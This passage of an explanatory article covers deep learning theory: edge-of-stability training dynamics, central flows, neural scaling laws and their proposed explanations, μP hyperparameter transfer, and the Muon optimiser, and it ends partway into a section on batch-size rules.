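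When the team cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 during training, the sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped at the new boundary. They found the same behaviour in eleven small image networks, each trained with two different losses, and in a transformer trained on text. Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues had conjectured something similar in 2020 from experiments with small batches, where the pattern is less clear.

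Following the textbook would take far more training steps. In one standard image network, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when the team trained it with nearly infinitesimal steps. To keep the sharpness below the boundary throughout, the learning rate would have to be under 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, it took 329, about a fiftieth as many. So guarantees that assume the loss falls at every step don't cover the learning rates anyone would want to use.

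### How the bouncing corrects itself

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why these runs don't fail. In their account, the weights move along a valley while bouncing between its walls. At a distance x from the valley floor, the loss is about ½Sx² higher than on the floor. In a real network S varies along the valley, and wherever S is smaller, so is the extra loss. The downhill direction on both walls therefore points partly towards the wider, flatter part of the valley, so the effect builds up from bounce to bounce instead of cancelling out. The textbook calculation misses this because it treats S as constant.

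If y is the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η, each step changes x and y approximately as follows:

new x = −(1 + ηy) × old x

new y = old y + η(α − ½βx²)

The number α measures how fast ordinary training raises the sharpness, and β how strongly the bouncing lowers it. The result is a cycle:

1. While x is small, the sharpness rises steadily.
2. Once y is positive, the swings grow at every step.
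3. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall.
4. When y becomes negative, the swings shrink, and the cycle begins again.

With a change of variables, these become the equations ecologists use to model predators and prey. Damian and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent stays close to the path it would take if the sharpness were constrained not to exceed 2/η.

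Their analysis covers bouncing in one direction, but real networks usually bounce in several at once, and the directions interact chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, got round this by following only the average path. Averaged over many steps, x is zero but x² isn't. They wrote σ² for the average of x² and asked what value would hold the sharpness at exactly 2/η. With one bouncing direction, only σ² = 2α/β does so, and the average path, or "central flow", is then

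rate of change of weights = −η × (slope of loss + ½σ² × slope of sharpness)

The general version handles any number of directions. The team tested it on six architectures, including a convolutional network, a transformer and Mamba, a newer design for sequences. In a vision transformer with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 around step 2,900, and a second direction reached it around step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the real weights throughout, while a path calculated without the bouncing drifted far from them. The theory also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the average size of the swings in three directions, without fitting any constants to the run.

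Along the central flow the loss never rises, so the jagged loss curves that engineers see are steady progress with bouncing on top. The team also studied RMSProp, which adjusts the step size for each parameter and is a close relative of Adam, one of the most popular training methods. They found that RMSProp's bouncing steers it towards flatter regions, where it can take larger steps. Progress was slower when they switched off this steering in the equations, so the steering is part of the reason RMSProp is fast.

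These are some of the best quantitative predictions in the theory of deep learning, but they can't replace a training run. To calculate the central flow, a researcher has to keep measuring the network's curvature and how it changes, which is feasible only for small networks and small datasets. The theory takes the loss as given rather than deriving it from the architecture and the data. The derivation is informal, and the theory doesn't yet cover momentum, a common technique that carries over part of each step into the next. The theory is also less accurate at very high learning rates, with the usual loss for classifiers, and in networks whose functions have sharp corners, as many popular networks do.

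### Why does the valley narrow?

Self-stabilisation and the central flow both take the rise in sharpness as given, but nobody has explained it for realistic networks. Sharpness does rise in the network with two weights. If the weights start small and equal and the relationship to be learned has strength s, sharpness begins at s, falls to s/2 when the network is halfway to its target, and ends at 2s. For a relationship of strength 3, it goes from 3 to 1.5 to 6. Real networks often show the same brief dip before the rise, and theorists have proved that sharpness rises in deep linear networks under various conditions. But the doubling in the two-weight network is much smaller than the 350-fold increase in the standard image network.

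Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, found that the rise in sharpness depends on the network and the task and hardly at all on the training method. They trained three small architectures on CIFAR-10 with ten variants of gradient descent that differ in how they use past slopes, at learning rates from one ten-millionth to 1. After they adjusted for how much each variant amplifies its steps, the sharpness curves for each architecture almost coincided until shortly before the edge, but the curves differed between architectures. At the lowest learning rates, the sharpness ended below its starting value, which Lee and Lee take as evidence that the rise isn't universal. However, every run lasted 200,000 steps, so the slowest covered only the beginning of the path and might have sharpened later.

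Small batches are a bigger complication, since almost everybody trains with them. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) explains that each batch has its own loss, so the weights don't move over a single fixed landscape. The sharpness of the full loss usually settles below 2/η, and smaller batches push it lower. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) found that a different quantity, Batch Sharpness, does settle near 2/η across a range of batch sizes and learning rates. Batch Sharpness is the curvature of each batch's loss in the direction of that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. Occasionally, several unusually sharp batches in a row caused a spike, which may explain some of the sudden jumps in loss that engineers see.

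Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, extended self-stabilisation to this case. Random differences between batches add to the bouncing, and the extra bouncing pushes the sharpness further down. They calculated that it should settle below 2/η by

gap = ηβ × noise / 4α

where the noise is the variance of the batch slopes in the sharpest direction. Halving the batch size roughly doubles this variance, so it should roughly double the gap if nothing else changes. Liao and colleagues report that the formula agreed with measurements on three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10. It still requires measured values of α and β, and nobody knows whether training with small batches has a central flow at all, because the randomness may leave no single path to average around.

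The link to generalisation is even less certain. Networks trained with small batches tend to do better on new data, and many researchers attribute this to the flatter places where training ends, but sharpness alone can't be the reason. In the network with two weights, a = 1 and b = 1 give a product of 1 and a sharpness of 2, while a = 10 and b = 0.1 give the same product and a sharpness of about 100. Both networks produce identical outputs for every input, so they must do equally well on new data. Flatness could still be a useful sign when researchers compare solutions that training reaches, but they would need to explain what it indicates. The 2021 paper makes no claim about generalisation, and Cohen, Damian and colleagues set it aside because the best results usually need small batches, which their theory doesn't cover.

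### What an image generator invents

Some recent theories predict what a trained network will produce without modeling how it changes during training. The best examples concern diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

A diffusion model that removed noise perfectly for its training set could only reproduce the pictures in that set. The best guess at the clean picture is an average of the training pictures, weighted by how likely each one is to have produced the noisy version. As the noise fades, one training picture gets all the weight. Real diffusion models make new pictures, so they must differ from the perfect answer in some helpful way.

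A model can fall short of perfect by looking at only a small area at a time. Suppose the training set contains two pictures of two pixels each, one all black and the other all white. A perfect model can generate only those two. A model that cleans up each pixel without looking at the other will also generate black next to white and white next to black. In a large picture, patches from different training images can combine in an enormous number of ways. The small detectors of a convolutional network limit it in a similar way, which may explain how such a model could draw a hand with six fingers, since every small patch of the hand can look right.

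Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli published a theory along these lines in 2025. Simon and colleagues, including Kamb, report that assuming diffusion models are biased toward using local information, or toward adapting to the geometric structure of images, leads to accurate quantitative predictions of their behavior. Such a theory explains originality as a specific departure from an explicit formula.

But local detectors can't be the whole explanation. Simon and colleagues also describe experiments in which very different diffusion models, some convolutional and some transformer-based, produced nearly identical pictures from the same noise. A transformer can combine information from anywhere in a picture, so its architecture doesn't force it to work locally. If it does so anyway, it must have learned to during training, probably partly because of the pictures it was trained on.

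## Can theory explain why bigger models get predictably better?

The most accurate predictions about training apply to small networks, and to make these predictions researchers have to keep measuring the network. Yet engineers can forecast the loss of a very large language model before they train it, using a one-line formula called a scaling law. Researchers found scaling laws by plotting the results of many training runs, and they still disagree about why the laws hold.

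### A straight line on a graph

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters to predict the next token of web text. The loss was the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. As long as the model had plenty of data and training time, its loss followed a power law:

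loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary and token positions. Multiplying N by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a cut of about 16 percent. The formula gives a loss of 2.83 for 100 million parameters and 2.38 for a billion, which is like raising the typical probability of the right token from 5.9 to 9.3 percent. Each further factor of ten cuts the loss by another 16 percent, so the graph is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. But the returns diminish quickly, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters.

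Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computing power, with an exponent of 0.050. The network's shape had little effect on the loss, even when they varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" compares its formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules, and expresses the hope that somebody will find the underlying theory. The paper also acknowledges that the formulas cannot hold forever, because at around a trillion parameters the law for computing power predicts a lower loss than the law for data allows.

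### Spending the same budget differently

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the same amount of computation can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase in computation into model size. With ten times as much computation, they would have made the model about five times larger and used about twice as much text.

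Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with the same computing budget as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but on four times as much data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

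The two recommendations differ greatly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) writes the 2020 advice as formulas. For a budget of 10²³ operations, these formulas give a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens. The usual summary of the 2022 result, about 20 tokens per parameter, gives 29 billion parameters and 580 billion tokens for the same budget.

Researchers explain the earlier mistake in different ways. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes it to extrapolating from the early part of training runs. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) reproduced the disagreement by changing whether they counted the parameters that represent the vocabulary. These make up a larger share of small models than of large ones, so leaving them out changes the slope of the fitted line. If that is right,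 companies built models several times too large partly because of which parameters were counted, an error that the good fit of the 2020 curves did not reveal.

Hoffmann and colleagues used a formula with a floor:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Estimates of the exponents depend heavily on this floor. Suppose the floor is 2, and the loss above it is 1 and falls with an exponent of 0.3 as parameters increase. Ten times more parameters would then reduce the total loss from 3 to about 2.5. Someone who ignored the floor would calculate an exponent of only about 0.08 from those two totals. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its real size, so the published values are often not comparable.

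Even the 2022 values are uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the original data and disputed the reported estimates and their margins of error. It estimated the data exponent at 0.37, up from the original 0.28.

Engineers use these laws to plan a large run from a series of small ones, and to check whether a new architecture or training method keeps its advantage as models grow. Training on twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. But *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes how developers now train smaller models on more text than this ratio implies, because smaller models are cheaper to run after training. Developers are also running short of new text, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists training repeatedly on the same data among the cases that most need a theory.

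A fitted formula may no longer hold after changes like these. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that both its form and its constants can depend on the architecture and the range of sizes. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) sensibly recommends judging a scaling law by how well it extrapolates, since a curve can fit the existing points closely and still mispredict points beyond them.

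### Regions, skills and crowded directions

An early explanation derives the improvement from the geometry of the data. A photograph may contain thousands of numbers, but realistic photographs vary in far fewer independent ways. Mathematicians describe such data as lying on a manifold, a curved surface with a smaller number of dimensions, d. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020), by Sharma and Kaplan, proposes that a network divides this surface into small regions and fits a simple function in each. Halving the width of every region takes 2^d times as many regions, and so about 2^d times as many parameters. If each function is linear, its error shrinks with the square of the region's width, and the squared error with the fourth power. The loss, measured as squared error, then falls as N^(−4/d), where N is the number of parameters.

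An exponent of 0.076 would mean that text has about 53 dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan measured d from the distances between neighbouring points in the last layer of trained networks, so the measurement depended on the same networks whose scaling it was supposed to explain. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) gives some evidence that the inputs matter more than the task. When the researchers merged the labels of an image dataset into broader classes, the exponent for data stayed the same. But Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, caution that real data often departs from the tidy surfaces that such theories assume.

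In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills and that it learns the most frequently used ones first. If the frequency of the kth most common skill is proportional to 1/k^(1+a), then after a model has learned the first n skills, the ones it still lacks make up a share of all skill use proportional to 1/n^a. A model with ten times the capacity learns ten times as many skills, so loss falls with capacity as a power law with exponent a. The team used a language model's gradients to sort its predictions into skills, and tentatively found frequencies that roughly matched the known exponent.

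This theory also links the exponents for model size and data. A skill that comes up half as often takes twice as much text to learn, so if the size exponent is a, the data exponent should be a/(1 + a). The Chinchilla replication's size exponent of 0.35 gives a data exponent of 0.26. That is close to the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues reported but far from the replication's own 0.37, so the theory's success depends on which fit is right. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the skills model gets the size exponent right but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with the number of training steps. It offers an alternative model in which the exponents for size and training steps are equal.

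*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) attributes the law to overlap among the model's internal representations. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, or a direction in space, and the length of the list is the model's width. The model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, and many more concepts, with a width of at most a few thousand. The directions can't all be at right angles, so they overlap and interfere with one another. Researchers call this superposition.

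Geometry limits how small the overlaps can be. For 50,000 directions in a space of width 1,000, the largest squared overlap must be at least about 0.00098. At width 2,000, that minimum falls to about 0.00048. If the loss comes mainly from interference between overlapping directions, doubling the width should halve the loss, almost regardless of how common each concept is.

The team tested this in a small network that compresses a list of features and reconstructs it. They controlled the crowding with a setting that shrinks or enlarges the weights. With little crowding, the network stored the most common features and ignored the rest, and the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. With heavy crowding, it stored all the features, and the loss was close to a power law for all three frequency patterns they compared, with an exponent near 1. Very uneven frequencies could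 make the exponent larger.

They then examined four families of public language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The overlaps shrank roughly in proportion to 1/width, and the fitted exponent for the loss was 0.91 ± 0.04. This is good support for the mechanism, but the wider models in these families are also deeper. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of the errors from the layers, and that the agreement depends on those errors shrinking at a similar rate.

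### Do the architecture and the optimiser set the slope?

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, extend this to a theory in which the data hardly affects the exponents at all. They propose that

loss = L₀ + a/T^(1/3) + b/width + c/depth

where T is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate, L₀ is the floor, and a, b and c depend on the details. The width term comes from crowding. The depth term arises if each layer makes a similar correction with its own random error, because averaging independent errors reduces their squared size in proportion to their number. The training term comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's output scores into probabilities. As the model becomes confident in the right tokens, the slopes that drive training fade, and progress slows down in a characteristic way.

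A transformer's parameter count is roughly proportional to width² × depth. Making it ten times wider and ten times deeper multiplies the parameters by 1,000 and cuts the last two terms to a tenth, which gives a size exponent of 1/3. The exponent for data should also be 1/3 if the model sees each piece of text once. The Chinchilla replication's values of 0.35 and 0.37 are close. Liu and Gore let the training exponent vary in fits to four models from the public Pythia family and got values between 0.31 and 0.37.

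In this theory, a better optimiser changes *a* but not the exponent, so it saves the same proportion of training time at every scale. Results so far from Muon, a recent rival to Adam, fit this. The theory also implies that the number of training steps matters more than the supply of new text, which would help developers who are running out of new text. Liu and Gore call this a hypothesis, and the Pythia models cover too narrow a range of sizes to test the width and depth terms well.

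Others doubt that the exponents are so tidy. Simon and colleagues think the observed values don't look like simple fractions, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* describes them as depending more on the data than on the architecture. The two views can't both be right about the same models, though each might hold at a different stage of training.

### Why a good fit proves little

All these theories predict a power law, so finding one does little to decide between them. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) offers a model that includes several of the earlier explanations as special cases. A theorist can also choose the number of dimensions or the skill frequencies after seeing the exponent, which guarantees that the theory will match it.

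Power laws are common in language. By Zipf's law, for example, the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether these patterns cause the power laws in the loss by training small transformers on data with no power law in it. They built a random network of 8,192 points and about 53,000 links, and generated sequences by moving from each point to a randomly chosen neighbour. The transformers had to predict the next point. Their loss still followed power laws, with exponents of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for the amount of data, and an exponential curve fitted much worse.

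They also trained transformers on real text and on increasingly simplified imitations of it. The exponent for size changed steadily as the text became simpler, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. So the loss can follow a power law without one in the data, but the data can still affect the slope. The 0.5 is well above Liu and Gore's 1/3, although the transformers were small, with only two layers.

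*From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) makes the same point mathematically. In the model it analyses, data with an exact power law can produce a loss that falls faster than any power law, and data without one can produce a power-law loss.

A theory does much better if it can predict the exponent from measurements of the data, and the prediction matches the training runs. Simon and colleagues call this a decisive test. It rules out adjusting the theory afterwards, and rival theories will usually predict different exponents. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives the existence of a scaling law from Zipf's law, but doesn't predict the exponents seen in practice.

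### Predicting the slope from the text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to passing the test. It derives the exponent for data from two properties of the training text, for models that are large enough and trained for long enough that only the amount of text limits their performance.

One property is how quickly the connection between two tokens weakens with distance. Knowing one word helps a good deal in predicting the next word, but very little in predicting a word fifty places later. The team measured the strongest correlation between tokens n places apart and found that it falls roughly as n^(−β). The other property is how much a longer context helps in predicting the next token. The uncertainty about that token, given the previous n tokens, falls towards its floor roughly as n^(−γ).

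The prediction then follows in three steps:

1. In a text of P tokens, random variation produces false correlations of size about 1/√P. A model can detect a real correlation only if it is larger than this, so it can use context only up to a distance n* at which n*^(−β) equals P^(−1/2). This gives n* = P^(1/(2β)).
2. Suppose the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance. Its remaining excess loss is then the uncertainty that longer context would have removed, which is proportional to n*^(−γ).
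3. Substituting the first result into the second gives an excess loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

The team applied this to TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and to WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| β, from correlations between tokens | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| γ, from the benefit of longer context | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
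| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Predicted cut in excess loss from ten times more text | 35 percent | 28 percent |

They then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within their margins of error. The measurements used all eight points of the WikiText curve and up to ten of the first twelve points of the TinyStories curve. Agreement is not expected at the far end, because the models there are running out of context to use.

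The theory also predicts a separate learning curve for each context length, which is a harder test than predicting a single slope. If β and γ are right, dividing the amount of text by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ should make the curves coincide, and they nearly did. With one type of transformer on TinyStories, however, they coincided better with a β of 0.6 to 0.7 than with the measured 0.88. The team also checked the assumption in step 2 and found that models did improve within the usable distance faster than the overall loss fell.

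This result is impressive because no constant was adjusted to fit the learning curves. But it is not quite a prediction from the text alone. β can be found by counting pairs of tokens, but long contexts are too varied to find γ the same way, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of models trained on the most text. Several kinds of model gave similar values, including one that looks up matching passages instead of using a neural network, so γ seems to be a property of the text. Still, anyone using the theory to decide whether to train a large model would first need a fairly good model to estimate γ.

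The WikiText correlations also follow two different power laws, one at short distances and one at long distances. The team used the short-distance law because their models could use only a few tens of tokens at a time. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once. Liu and Gore argue that exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 fit only the early part of a language model's training, and that the loss later falls more steeply, with an exponent near 1/3. Part of the difference may arise because Cagnetta and colleagues leave out the floor when they rescale their curves. Training a model on far more text, with the exponent calculated beforehand, would help settle the disagreement.

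In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) worked out how loss depends on model size in a much simpler case. Their model predicts each token from only the one before it, and its width limits how well it can tell tokens apart. Assuming that word frequencies follow Zipf's law, they calculated how the loss should fall as the width grows, and experiments on two collections of real text closely matched their predictions. Large language models use far more context than the previous word, so this result tests one mechanism and is weak evidence about their exponents. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues judged that no theory could yet reliably predict exponents in advance across realistic cases, though they cited Cagnetta and colleagues' work as progress.

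### Loss and abilities

Even a perfect theory of these exponents would predict only the average loss. The forecast does carry over to other kinds of writing, since Kaplan and colleagues found that when a model improved on web text, it improved about as much on books and Wikipedia. But people want to know whether a model will be able to write a working program or find the error in a proof, and gaining such an ability may barely change the average. Suppose an ability affects one token in 100,000, and acquiring it lowers the loss on those tokens by 5. The average loss falls by 0.00005, too little to notice on a graph.

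Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a smooth fall in loss could hide large changes in what a model can do, just as smooth economic growth doesn't reveal the technologies behind it. The skills theory of Michaud and colleagues shows how this could happen, since many abilities that each appear quite suddenly can add up to a smooth curve. Two models with the same loss may also differ in what they can do. Liu and colleagues suggest that the degree of crowding in a model's internal representations could affect how well it reasons or how much it gains from later training. Developers now also improve results by letting a finished model do more computation on each question, which doesn't change its training loss.

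## Has theory changed how models are built?

Scaling laws changed how companies divide their computing budgets, but engineers were using them before anyone could explain them. Their success came from careful measurement, so they are a poor test of whether theory is useful. Methods that theorists had an argument for early on are better tests, because we can check whether engineers then built something differently and got better results for the same money.

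### Tuning a small model in place of a large one

The learning rate that suits a narrow network is usually wrong for a wide one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 at widths from 256 to 8,192 units. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. At the narrowest network's best learning rate, the widest one did very badly or failed to train.

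The drift occurs because each hidden unit in a wider network adds up more weight changes. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its slope, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate. A hidden unit in a network of width 256 adds up 256 weighted inputs. If each input is about 1 and each weight moves by 0.001 in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by about 0.256. At width 8,192, the same learning rate raises it by about 8.2.

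Ordinary settings account for a network's width only before training. The weights are random then, so the terms in each unit's sum partly cancel and the total grows with the square root of the width. Training makes the terms line up, and the total then grows in proportion to the width.

Dividing the learning rate by 32 everywhere would bring the 8.2 back down to 0.256, but it would also slow the first layer's learning. In a language model, that layer turns each token into a list of numbers. Each number comes from a single weight however wide the network is, so those weights still need the original learning rate.

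Maximal update parameterisation, or μP, gives each kind of weight its own rule, so that a training step changes every layer's output by about the same amount at any width. Suppose a learning rate of 0.001 works best with Adam at width 256. The table shows what the rules prescribe at width 8,192, 32 times wider.

| | Width 256 | Width 8,192, ordinary settings | Width 8,192, μP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, input weights | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
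| Learning rate, hidden weights | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000031 |
| Learning rate, output weights | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000031 |
| Typical starting size, hidden weights | 0.063 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Typical starting size, output weights | 0.063 | 0.011 | 0.002 |

The rules came from earlier mathematical theory about infinitely wide networks, which showed that every workable way of scaling the settings leads to either lazy or rich training. μP is the rich version. Practitioners had long guessed a large model's settings from a small one's, with what Yang and colleagues call hit-or-miss results.

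Their biggest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. They shrank the width to 256, leaving about 40 million parameters, then searched for good settings on this small model and copied them to the large one without further tuning. The whole search used 7 percent of the compute needed to train the large model once, and testing even one alternative setting at full size would have required another full training run. The resulting model was about as good as the published GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters.

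That comparison is not clean. The team also retrained the 6.7-billion-parameter model with its original settings, but discovered after the experiments that this version used a different form of attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another. They had also switched the tuned model to higher-precision arithmetic because it kept diverging. A smaller test on a translation model is more convincing. On the same budget, the team tried either five settings on the full model or 64 on a version a quarter as wide. The typical score was 35.00 with the first approach and 35.33 with the second. When the team copied the small model's settings without the μP rules, training diverged.

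The theory predicts how the best learning rate changes with width, but someone still has to find that rate for the small model. Settings for weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and for other measures against overfitting don't transfer reliably. The experiments suggest that settings also carry over to deeper networks, but with more exceptions and without the same theoretical support.

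μP works better than its own theory can justify. The argument shows that the best settings should converge as the width approaches infinity, but it doesn't say that they will be close by width 256. For the method to be useful, the small model also has to be much worse than the large one while sharing its best learning rate. Otherwise nobody would need the large one. Yang and colleagues could not explain why the learning rate settles so much sooner than the loss. Simon and colleagues cite later evidence that a few summary statistics of the network settle quickly as width increases, and that these roughly determine the best settings.

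Most companies keep their training recipes private, so it is hard to tell how many use μP. Yang and colleagues released software for it, and *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) builds it into a recipe for training language models at industrial scale. But developers also have an empirical alternative, which is to find the best settings for several small models, fit a power law to them and extrapolate to larger ones. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes this as common practice for large models and uses it.

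### Muon

An optimiser is a rule for turning slopes into changes in the weights. The standard one for language models, AdamW (Adam with weight decay), adjusts each weight separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and others introduced in 2024, treats the weights of a hidden layer as a grid, with a row for each output and a column for each input, and adjusts the whole grid together.

In a layer with two inputs and two outputs, the downhill slopes for the four weights might form the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). This grid is the sum of two patterns. One responds to the sum of the inputs and has strength 3, and the other responds to their difference and has strength 1. Adam's first step divides each slope by its own size, which gives the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). This removes the difference pattern, so the layer learns nothing about it from this step. Muon keeps both patterns and sets the strength of each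 to 1, which gives the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). In a large network, equalizing the strengths stops a few patterns from dominating the update.

Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse supplied the theoretical idea in 2024, which is that an optimiser should take the step that lowers the loss most for its size. The best step depends on how size is measured. If size is the largest change to any single weight, the best step is Adam's first one. If it is the most that the change can stretch any input, a measure called the spectral norm, the best step is Muon's. In the example, a Muon step that stretches inputs by at most 1 lowers the loss by about 4 units. Adam's step has to be half as large to stay within the same limit, and lowers the loss by about 3. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues that stretch is the more sensible measure because a layer's function is to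 transform its inputs.

Separating the patterns exactly would take too long, so Muon scales the grid down and applies the formula 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵ five times. The formula acts on all the strengths at once. A pattern with strength 0.1 ends up at about 0.71, and one with strength 0.01 at about 0.70. Liu and colleagues got a more accurate answer with ten repetitions, but this did not improve their models.

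Theory and experiment are hard to separate in Muon's history. Its PyPI page lists Bernstein and Newhouse among Muon's authors, but Muon's first successes were speed records for training small models. Without its running averages, Shampoo, an older optimiser published in 2018, takes the same step as Muon.

The theory also failed to predict a practical problem. Liu and colleagues at the Chinese company Moonshot AI found that Muon's advantage faded in larger models trained on more text, because the weights kept growing. They fixed this by adding weight decay. Theory came after the fix, when *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* showed that Muon with weight decay implicitly limits how far each layer can stretch its inputs. In 2026, Qi, Chen and colleagues were still asking in *Delving into Muon and Beyond* which aspects of Muon drive its behaviour.

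Before multiplying by the learning rate, Muon changes the weights in a 4,096 × 4,096 grid by an average of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, while AdamW typically changes them by 0.2 to 0.4. Liu and colleagues used a short calculation to rescale Muon's steps to match AdamW's, so engineers could switch optimisers and keep the learning rate they had already tuned. PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, now includes Muon with a choice between this rescaling and one that Bernstein derived from the spectral norm.

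### How much faster is it?

In February 2025, Liu and colleagues reported that Muon matched AdamW with about 52 percent of the training computation. Three months later, *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* reported that Muon needed 10 to 15 percent less training text than AdamW.

Wen, Hall and colleagues then compared AdamW with ten newer optimisers on models of 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each one thoroughly. They found that many researchers had been comparing their new optimisers with a badly tuned AdamW. In one popular recipe for a 100-million-parameter model, changing only AdamW's learning rate made training up to twice as fast. Compared with a well-tuned AdamW, Muon and similar optimisers were up to 1.4 times as fast in the smallest models and only 1.1 times as fast in the largest. Moonshot's comparison had also used less text per parameter than the tests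 that produced the 1.1 figure.

In a follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, some of the same researchers used a theory about weight decay to recover much of the lost advantage (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026). Normalisation largely cancels any change in the overall size of a layer's weights, so mainly their direction matters. A sideways step of 0.1 turns weights with a total length of 10 by about 0.01 radians, but only half as far if the length has grown to 20. Weight decay is useful because it controls the length and so how fast the weights turn.

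Their method, Hyperball, directly controls how far the weights turn by fixing both their length and the size of each step. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would have needed 1.2 to 1.3 times as much text to match Muon with Hyperball. Ordinary Muon's advantage was about 10 percent. Hyperball's gain grew with longer training. It also made the best learning rate more stable, with a shift of only about 1.4 times across a wide range of widths and depths. In this case, theory came before the practical improvement.

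In the largest comparison from 2026, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA trained models of up to 72 billion parameters. They found Muon's clearest advantage at very large batch sizes, where AdamW's results got worse. Large batches let a company spread the work over more chips and finish sooner. The largest Muon model, trained with batches of 50 million tokens, reached a lower loss than an AdamW model trained with batches of 25 million. It averaged 63.5 on coding tests, against 59.0 for AdamW, but did worse on mathematics, with 80.8 against 84.0. The Muon run also increased its batch size gradually at the start and the AdamW run did not, so the gains may not all come from the optimiser.

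Muon's extra computation can cancel its advantage over AdamW. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) trained two tiny language models on a single chip. Muon performed better when both optimisers were given the same amount of text, but AdamW performed better when both were given the same amount of time, because Muon's update took more than half of its training time. They warn against applying this result to large models, and rightly, since NVIDIA's measurements on Moonshot's Kimi K2 show Muon slowing the rest of the training work by only about 2 percent.

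Some large developers have adopted Muon. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a variant of it, and PyTorch reports that Zhipu AI used Muon for GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives DeepSeek-V4 as another example. But in November 2026, *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* still described AdamW as the standard optimiser for this kind of training.

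### Rules for batch size

With plain gradient descent, engineers who double the batch size often double the learning rate too. The reason is that two steps on separate batches come to nearly the same thing as one step of twice the size on both:

weights − η × slope A − η × slope B = weights − 2η × (average of slopes A and B)

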